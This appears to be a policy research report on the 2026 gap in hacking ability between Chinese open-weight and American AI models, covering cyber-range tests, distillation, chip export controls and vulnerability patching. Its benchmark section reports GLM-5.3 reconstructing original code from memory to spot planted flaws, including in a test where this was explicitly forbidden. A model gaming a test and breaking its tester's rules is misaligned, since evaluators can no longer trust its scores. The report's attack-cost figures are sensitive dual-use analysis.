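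GLM-5.3 was announced a little over four months after Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI estimated a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be January or February 2026. By that estimate, the committees were wrong to say that the six-month assumption no longer held.

The estimates conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI's index covers many kinds of hacking test, while Anthropic was writing about exploits. Mythos Preview was also such a jump that few American models score just below it. If a Chinese model does, the most recent American model at or below its level may be one from February. A tester who counts back to that model will report a lag of about six months, even if the Chinese model needs only a slight improvement to reach Mythos Preview's April level. The same score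 could then be described as "nearly as good as Mythos Preview" or "six months behind".

In October, Irregular added a result on longer attacks. It tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

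Irregular also found a reason to distrust bug-finding scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory. It could then look for differences between the original and the altered version, which is much easier than noticing a flaw in unfamiliar code. The test's rules allowed this, but GLM-5.3 also did it repeatedly in a separate test where Irregular had explicitly forbidden it.

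American models do this as well, so it doesn't show that Z.ai's results are uniquely inflated. But it does mean that a high score on well-known open-source software is weaker evidence of how a model would do on a company's private code. CyberGym also draws its flaws from public projects, but it tests a different task, and nobody has shown that memory explains GLM-5.3's score there.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hardest range

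Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the model "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models" in programming, agent tasks and knowledge. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%.

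The claim about hacking came from a government tester, UK AISI. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than "The Last Ones". Unlike most who claim parity, AISI specified exactly which American model and which tests it meant. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results.

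The first range, "Doing Life", is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and its weaker login methods switched off. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed all of them in three of ten attempts and averaged 20 steps. Mythos 5 did so in two attempts and averaged 19.

In "Doing Life Advanced", the model starts with no passwords outside a network of fully patched machines, and its only way in is a vulnerable website. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never got past step 21, but the two did about equally well on average. Neither model completed the hardest range, "Zero Energy", in 12 attempts.

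UK AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 for these tests. It ran Kimi K3.1 Pro through the service Moonshot offers any customer, and the model refused nothing. A successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost about the same, an attacker would spend around $140 for each success on the first range and $420 on the second.

Even with "comparable" results, Mythos 5 could be much better or worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro, because two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. UK AISI warns that it can't rule out modest differences. The similar averages on both ranges are better evidence of equality than the number of complete runs. The networks had no active defenders, and the builders had planted a route in both "Doing Life" ranges. The institute did not test exploit development, the skill in which Kimi K3 had been furthest behind in July.

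Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, within the 4 to 7 months that UK AISI had estimated in July. The institute concluded that the gap had broadly held. It said that models anyone could download had become more dangerous, however, because the large advances American companies had made in the spring were now reaching them.

Mythos 5 was no longer the best American model by then. A week before the Kimi comparison, UK AISI had reported that OpenAI's two Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the latter's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin (2026) described the newer model's result in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

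Twelve runs are enough to show a difference here. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least 74%, while no successes in 12 runs suggest a rate of at most 26%. The setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start calls for some caution about its exact ability on this range, but it hardly explains a difference this large.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was already behind GPT-6 Astra on one cyber range when it was released, before GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in November. Moonshot's launch post compares it with GPT-6 Astra, so that model was already out. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on a programming test, but it could not complete the range, on which GPT-6 Astra never failed.

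The Zero Energy results don't show how many months behind the model is. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best American models of the summer, also failed every attempt, and the range scores any model that never finishes as zero, whether it is close to a breakthrough or far from one.

### Whether equality comes first in finding flaws

The table lists each claim with the best outside evidence. The last column gives the American model closest in hacking ability and the time between the two announcements.

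| Model | Claim | Outside evidence | Closest American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June | Matched Mythos at finding bugs (SecureWorld) | 21% against Mythos Preview's 57% on ExploitBench (CAISI) | Opus 4.6, 4 months |
| 360's system | Equivalent to Mythos (360) | Absent from CAISI's and Z.ai's comparisons | Unknown |
| Kimi K3, July | Nearly equal to the best models (Moonshot) | No takeovers on 41 flaws, against an average of 20 (UK AISI and CAISI) | Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on one range, 3 to 5 months |
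| GLM-5.3, August | Ahead on CyberGym (Z.ai) | Strong at complete exploits, like Mythos Preview (Fasano and colleagues) | Mythos Preview on exploits, 4 months; 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Comparable to Mythos 5 on three ranges (UK AISI) | The claim is itself an outside finding; exploits not tested | Mythos 5, 4½ months |

These results suggest that Chinese models catch up in finding flaws before they catch up in exploiting them. GLM-5.3 is the clearest example, as it tied on CyberGym but trailed by 24 points on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 was less than four points behind Fable 5 on CyberGym but 46 points behind on ExploitBench.

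The pattern may have more to do with the tests than with Chinese companies. The eight models in Z.ai's table all scored between 77% and 85% on CyberGym, which has become so easy that models months apart look equal. GLM-5.2 came within a point of Opus 4.8 on that test but scored 16 points below it on ExploitBench. CyberGym also describes each flaw to the model, so its scores reveal little about finding unknown flaws. Showing that Chinese models catch up in discovery first would require comparing models on a hard test of discovery, ideally on private code that none of them could have memorized.

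Weaker American models show the same pattern. In Z.ai's table, Opus 4.8 was less than six points behind Fable 5 on CyberGym but 38 behind on ExploitBench. A model must trigger a flaw before it can exploit it, so any weaker model will look further behind the leader at later steps.

The evidence doesn't show that Chinese models always catch up on exploits and long attacks in the same order. GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on UK AISI's range than on the institute's short tasks, which suggests that models catch up on long attacks last. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a June model on ranges before anyone had published a comparable result for its exploits. Two companies with different training methods may also progress in a different order.

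The evidence is much clearer that Chinese models have matched earlier American ones. No outside test found a Chinese model as good at hacking as the best American model available when the Chinese model was released. GLM-5.3 approached Mythos Preview two months after Anthropic had released Mythos 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Mythos 5 when GPT-6 Astra was already in use. In the closest matches, the Chinese models lagged by about four months. That figure is more credible because the results come from different testers, tests and Chinese companies. But it describes only the best Chinese models on selected skills, and Epoch AI's longer estimate for GLM-5.3 shows how much the lag depends on the selection.

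## What widens the gap and what narrows it

Chinese models stayed roughly four to eight months behind American ones through 2026, while the best models on both sides improved quickly. Something was therefore roughly offsetting Chinese companies' disadvantages. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the sources of China's ability into those that are homegrown (Chinese chips, researchers and data) and those that come from the United States, which include smuggled chips, training on American models' outputs, purchased practice environments and espionage. The distinction matters because if American companies slowed down, the American sources would probably stop adding to China's ability, while the homegrown ones would continue to.

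### Why chips matter

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Training a similar model on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion, or about 7 × 10^24, operations.

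Analysts often measure computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but in practice it reaches perhaps 40% of that. A training run that would take three weeks on 10,000 H100s would take nine months on 750, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

The larger Chinese companies can manage a single run like this, but the chip shortage does more to limit the work around it. Researchers try most new ideas on small models before risking a large run, so a company with fewer chips tests fewer ideas. Agents also occupy chips for as long as they work, so a company with ten times as many chips can have ten times as many agents practising tasks, searching software for flaws or helping with research. Serving paying customers uses the same chips.

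In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that China was 6 to 18 months behind the United States in AI, mainly because it lacked computing power rather than talent (Li 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*).

### Huawei's output and the Horinger estimate

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it also restricts the machines that make them. China's main domestic supplier is Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its total output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

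Huawei's tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips contain memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled from abroad. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Shilov (2026) reported in September that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad, which is consistent with a shortage.

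In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one large site in Inner Mongolia. They bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. The size and type of these units show how much heat they can remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, about 286 megawatts in all. Three of them seemed to be running, based on signs such as spinning fans and a plume of water vapour.

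Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips would have filled the three buildings. They arrived at about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

The 90% interval for Horinger's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, which is 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity if we take the Colossus 2 figure as exact. The satellite images show cooling equipment and not chips, so the true figure would be lower if the halls were half-empty. But even at the top of the interval, Horinger has only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, and Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

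Buildings and electricity are a smaller problem for China than chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. That ratio of a little over two to one is far below the ratio for chips, though they note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

Chinese companies are trying to manage with domestic chips. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a Z.ai site that reportedly uses only Chinese chips and is partly switched on. At full power it would be more than three times the size of Horinger. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Training on such chips is possible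 but costs more. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

The evidence for a large chip gap is therefore strong, but the length of the lag it causes is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computing power needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months. At that pace, a company with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power, and no other help, would take about two and a half years to match the leader. Chinese companies take four to eight months, so they either have far more computing power than Huawei's output suggests or need far less of it than the leaders did, and probably both.

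### Smuggled and rented chips

Some Nvidia chips reach China illegally. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of passing them on, and its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has also accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the export controls cover. Neither allegation establishes how many chips Chinese companies obtained.

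Renting was simpler and, until November, mostly legal. A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips abroad without bringing them into China. *The New York Times* reported that one operator ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and buys but not of how much computing power it rents, because providers don't publish the figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know either unless it makes providers identify their customers. Any estimate of China's total computing power therefore includes a large unknown.

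The Commerce Department moved to close this route on 16 November. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that suppliers need a licence for any data centre in the world that provides companies based in China with computing power above a threshold equal to about 750 H100s. With that much computing power, the run in the earlier example takes nine months. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although American companies are exempt if they report every month. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that issued the rule, says the aim is to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments.

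Washington has loosened other controls and now allows some sales of the H200, an improved H100. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. But China's own government was contributing to the shortage in the spring. Graylin noted then that Beijing was requiring its companies to get approval before buying H200s, and that apparently none had been sold.

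### Distillation

Developers distil a model, called the teacher, by sending it many questions and training their own model, the student, to produce similar answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples.

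Distillation saves computing power. A weak model practising alone may need thousands of attempts to find a good solution, if it finds one at all, while the teacher model can supply one immediately. A team can obtain that answer once and train on it many times. Developers everywhere use distillation, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. When American officials complained about distillation in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended it as standard practice.

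Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, collects the company's figures. Anthropic said operators linked to Alibaba used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges in suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

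American agencies backed the accusations in a September advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun. Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026) lists the methods the advisory described, including bulk subscriptions and resellers that hide who is asking. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee went further, finding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models and that American firms help by selling training data to Chinese developers.

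There is good evidence that Chinese companies distil, but the claim that distillation explains most of their progress is weaker. Anthropic produced the counts of distillation exchanges itself, and it has a stake in how Washington reads them. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company cited distillation when it asked for tighter export controls. Anthropic also attributed eight times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot made the stronger model of the summer. The counts cover different periods, so this is only weak evidence that distillation doesn't explain most of the progress.

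A better argument is that most of the narrowing came before the distillation campaigns the agencies describe, which they say have run since at least late 2024. SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's general index shows the American lead falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025, with the campaigns under way, the lead had grown to about nine points. Smaller efforts may have started earlier, and the lead might have grown more without distillation. But even SCSP, which wants stronger measures against distillation, warns that the narrowing doesn't prove what caused it.

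Graylin doubts that a country with as many AI researchers as China advances mainly by copying. Researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, he writes, and about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. These numbers show that China could make much of the progress on its own, but not whether it did. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

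### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

Kratsios wrote in an April 2026 memo that models made by unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only look comparable on selected tests. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), published the next day, gives a counterexample. Lebovic's team keeps a private test of ten hacking scenarios in which a model has to find and exploit a vulnerability. The team found the vulnerabilities itself, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both did better on this test than Claude Opus 4.6, the model they were allegedly distilled from.

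The flaws were not public, so neither model could have learned the answers from published reports. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and success on them doesn't establish that either Chinese model learned from Opus 4.6. If neither did, the result would be evidence of independent Chinese skill rather than evidence about distillation.

A student model can become more reliable than its teacher if developers train it only on the teacher's successful solutions. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of task 30% of the time. If developers have it try each task ten times and keep only the solutions that work, they will have at least one good solution for 97% of such tasks (1 − 0.7^10). Developers can also combine several teachers, or train the student further without a teacher.

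Filtering doesn't help with tasks the teacher never solves, because there are no solutions to copy. A follower that relied only on distillation could therefore become more reliable than an old American model but would struggle to solve tasks that no American model can solve. American models would also keep improving in the meantime. By the time Lebovic published his results, both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better than GLM-5.1.

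Hacking is a special case because American companies block many of the answers a student model would need to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that these blocks explain why Kimi K3 did so well at programming and so badly at exploits. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, whose filters stop advanced hacking requests. The explanation is plausible but untested, and Moonshot may instead have given the model little practice at hacking.

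### What GLM-5.3 implies for chip controls

A month after Kimi K3, Z.ai showed that a company could make a model much better at developing exploits without training a new base model. It built GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 through post-training alone, and the new model scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai trained the model in a larger and more varied set of environments, simulated workspaces in which it attempts a task and earns a reward if it succeeds. Some environments rewarded the model for finding vulnerabilities, and one required it to find out why a training system had slowed down, fix the problem and prove that the fix did no harm. The company needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some of them. A separate agent graded the results, and Z.ai used a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted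 a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

In this kind of training, the model learns from a program's response, so it can learn things that no teacher showed it. That makes GLM-5.3 the best evidence that a Chinese company can improve its models' hacking ability despite American filters. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Z.ai hasn't disclosed what data it used, and some of the tasks or solutions could have come from American models.

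An export-control licence threshold based on cluster size will probably hinder post-training less than it hinders the training of a new base model. Training a base model requires thousands of chips in constant communication for weeks or months. Much of post-training consists of having the model attempt tasks, which many separate groups of chips can do in parallel. Z.ai's method updates the model after single attempts, without waiting for a whole batch to finish, so slow attempts hold up fewer chips.

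Post-training still takes a lot of computing power, and Z.ai hasn't said how much it used. No one knows how much a company can improve one base model either, and Z.ai is still finding out. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design makes GLM-5.4 perform like a model with two or three trillion.

### Shared methods and hidden models

Chinese companies save computing power by learning from one another. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 in 2025 on DeepSeek's published V3 model, and DeepSeek trained several Qwen models on the outputs of R1. When one company runs an experiment and publishes the result, the others don't have to repeat it. This may help explain why China lags by only a short time despite its large shortage of chips, though nobody has measured how much it contributes.

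American companies can read the same papers and download the same weights. Graylin mentions that the American company behind the programming tool Cursor built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, and he expects most published Chinese advances to be used in American models. Sharing therefore narrows the gap less than it would if only Chinese companies benefited. It probably still helps the followers more, because a company that is short of chips gains more from an experiment it doesn't have to run.

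The leading American developers publish far less and keep some models to themselves for weeks or months. During that time, their employees can use a new model to write code and run experiments, and nobody outside can see or distil it. This secrecy adds to the American lead and also hides part of it. Restricted release has a similar effect, because Chinese developers can send questions to Fable far more easily than to the restricted Mythos.

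### Whether the gap is now widening

Reuters reported in late November that the Chinese company Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters that it had planned to release that month. One source blamed the delay partly on better American defences against distillation and said new limits on rented chips could push the launch into 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad, and it had already cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that losing all access to distillation would increase their lag to nine months, from between three and six.

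DeepSeek's estimate is also relevant to the older dispute. If it is right, distillation shortens the company's lag by three to six months, which is a lot in this competition. But DeepSeek would still be only nine months behind without it, so most of its ability must come from elsewhere. The estimate is a guess by people with an inside view, and it is more optimistic about the current lag than Liang was in July, when he put the minimum at six months.

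Anonymous sources at companies that oppose the American rules may exaggerate the harm, and a company that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame Washington. But admitting to a delay is bad for business, and admitting to relying on distillation is worse. The reports are credible evidence that releases are slowing. They describe expectations, though, and most of the longer delays would happen only if the companies lost access completely, which hasn't happened.

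UK AISI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models had fallen by July, and in December the institute judged that the gap was broadly unchanged. The Artificial Analysis index doesn't show how much the gap grew between August and December, because the index must have changed in between. In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60, three points behind Claude Opus 5. In December, Chinese models dropped out of the top ten, and the best of them was 18 points behind the leader. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 47, and it can hardly be 13 points worse than Kimi K3.

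Both sets of evidence can be right, partly because of timing. Testers in autumn measured models that companies had built with chips and data secured months earlier. The rule on rented chips can't have affected any score published in December, because it took effect on 19 November and gives data centres with existing Chinese customers 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Post-training could also keep the lag stable now but lead to a longer one later. Z.ai improved quickly in 2026 by training an existing base model further, which it could do with limited chips, but it ran into delays with GLM-5.5, a model about four times as large. If gains from the old base model run out before the new one is ready, Z.ai's progress will stall. Moonshot is less exposed to this problem because it already has a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

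Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new Chinese model came out no further behind than before. Suppose Moonshot's models are four months behind on the day they come out, and the lag then grows by a day for every day without a new one. The lag would average seven months if Moonshot released a model every six months, and ten months if it released one every year. Other Chinese companies would release models in between, so the country's average lag would grow by less than three months.

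American companies can also widen the gap by improving faster. OpenAI's Astra models moved far ahead on UK AISI's hardest range in the same weeks that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on easier ones. Such a jump, like the arrival of Mythos Preview in April, increases the distance to the newest model but not the lag in months, and a leader with more chips is better placed to make one. At the start of December, the evidence for a growing distance to the best American models was therefore stronger than the evidence for a longer lag in months. The first clear test of the new restrictions will be whether GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next major model arrive late, and how long ago the American models they match were released.

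## What a lead of a few months is worth in practice

The main argument for valuing a lead in hacking ability is that it gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models can find and exploit flaws at a certain level, their developers can offer them to the people who maintain important software and try to keep attackers out. Those people can then fix flaws before anyone can download an equally good model. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a window for defenders, and Anthropic started Project Glasswing for the same reason.

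For a single flaw, a subtraction shows whether the window is long enough:

time to spare = L − (F + V + R + I)

A lead gives defenders time to fix a flaw before attackers get a comparable model. In that time, a defender's model must find the flaw, people must verify it and report it to the software's maintainers, the maintainers must write a repair, and users must install it. If these steps take longer than the lead, attackers can use the flaw from when they get the model until users install the repair.

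### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. GLM-5.3 came close to it at building exploits, and Z.ai published its weights in late August, so the lead, L, was about 140 days. Suppose Mythos Preview found a flaw 30 days after the announcement, and people took another 20 days to verify and report it. Repairing it would take two weeks, the average Anthropic gave in May for a serious flaw. If users then took a month to install the update, the flaw would be gone from their systems after 94 days, about 46 days before the GLM-5.3 weights were published.

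On the same assumptions, a report had to reach the maintainers by about 12 July. When the weights came out, most users would still have been exposed to a flaw reported in August.

Both assumptions are probably optimistic. The two-week average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, so it leaves out flaws that take longer to fix. Many organisations also take longer than a month to install updates. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw used by EternalBlue, an exploit the NSA had developed and lost control of. Two months later the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers, mostly because their owners hadn't installed the update.

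Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a repair changed. The American security company CrowdStrike found that groups linked to China had exploited several new flaws two to six days after details became public, according to NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says*. GLM-5.3 is good at turning a known flaw into an exploit, so it endangers people who are slow to update, even if Glasswing found the flaw and the maintainers repaired it in time.

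### How many flaws maintainers repaired

Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source part of Glasswing. The table combines its May and November figures with those that Garrity (2026) examined in early September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Some of the May figures come from Openwall's (2026) record of them.

| Date (2026) | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Repaired |
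|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Around the end of August | 26,153 | about 2,500 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, maintainers had fixed about one in six of the flaws reported to them, and about one in 60 of all the flaws that Claude models had flagged. Garrity, of the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's list of individual findings. Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until a set period has passed, which may explain part of the difference.

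The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it "weird" that maintainers had repaired almost none of the flaws. Anthropic had already addressed this kind of doubt in its May update, which said that most flaws were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, that some repairs were hard to detect, and that maintainers were overloaded. By 20 August, the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 repairs were among those flaws, about three-quarters of them had no known repair. Some of the reports were unchecked, so an unknown number did not describe real flaws.

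The speed at which people could review and repair flaws limited how many were fixed. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% of them, according to Anthropic (2026), but more than 30,000 were still waiting. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers repaired 20 to 25 flaws a week before and after late August, so another month of lead at that pace would have produced about 100 more repairs.

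Anthropic tried to relieve the bottleneck in October with a service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies the problem as a shortage of human reviewers, but the service moves some of the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, the code library in which Mythos Preview had found one minor flaw in the spring, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

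The open-source totals don't include software that Glasswing's partners own, where repairs can be much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a publicly available model. They were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May, but Anthropic gave no total for repairs.

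Not every unrepaired flaw is an emergency. Claude rated 91.5% of one group of findings as serious, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. It took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number would also be low if maintainers had repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them.

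It is also unclear how many of the same flaws an attacker with GLM-5.3 would find. In 18 cases, maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it, so other people find some of them. VulnCheck cited more than 1,600 duplicates as further evidence of this, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of the company's own findings.

For most of the 140 days, only selected organisations could use the Mythos models. On 21 August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Smaller organisations therefore had little time to use the best model before GLM-5.3's weights came out, though they benefited from fixes to software they shared with Glasswing's partners. Chinese users benefited too, since a fix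 to Linux protects servers in both countries.

### Why published weights end the window

Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights, it could no longer withdraw the model or control who used it, so criminals everywhere gained access to it on the same day.

If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private, only Z.ai and those it chose to serve, possibly including the Chinese state, would have caught up. An official worried about Beijing should therefore measure the lag to the day a Chinese company has a working model, which comes before its release. For a bank worried about thieves, the date the weights are published matters more.

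Price also matters because it determines how many targets are worth attacking. The table shows the chance of success an attacker needs to break even, based on UK AISI's costs for one attempt at "The Last Ones" and assuming success is worth $1,000.

| Model | Cost of one attempt | Attempts for $1,000 | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | 11 | 8.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 21 | 4.6% |
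| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | 840 | 0.12% |

An attacker using DeepSeek V4 Pro can afford to fail at more than 800 companies for each one they break into. That makes small and unprofitable targets worth trying and favours a weak but cheap model wherever many networks are badly defended.

The cost difference remains when the comparison includes only tasks that both models always solve. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the other pairing, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so the real costs may have differed from these estimates.

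### What states have besides public models

The subtraction assumes that attackers are waiting for a better model, which is true of many criminals but not of Chinese and American intelligence services. These services were breaking into foreign networks long before AI models could help them.

China's state hackers draw on trained staff and shared tools. CrowdStrike's 2025 threat report, as quoted by The Stack, describes "training pipelines" that supply them with malicious software and techniques. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a contractor group that ran an automated scanning network from 2018 until June 2026 for a company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military. Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026) reports that one espionage group tied to an unnamed Asian country compromised at least 70 organisations in 37 countries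 in about a year. The report came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Hackers who already have access may not need a new exploit. In February 2024, American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, often using valid accounts and the systems' own administrative tools. Such an intruder could remain even if software makers repaired every flaw Mythos Preview found.

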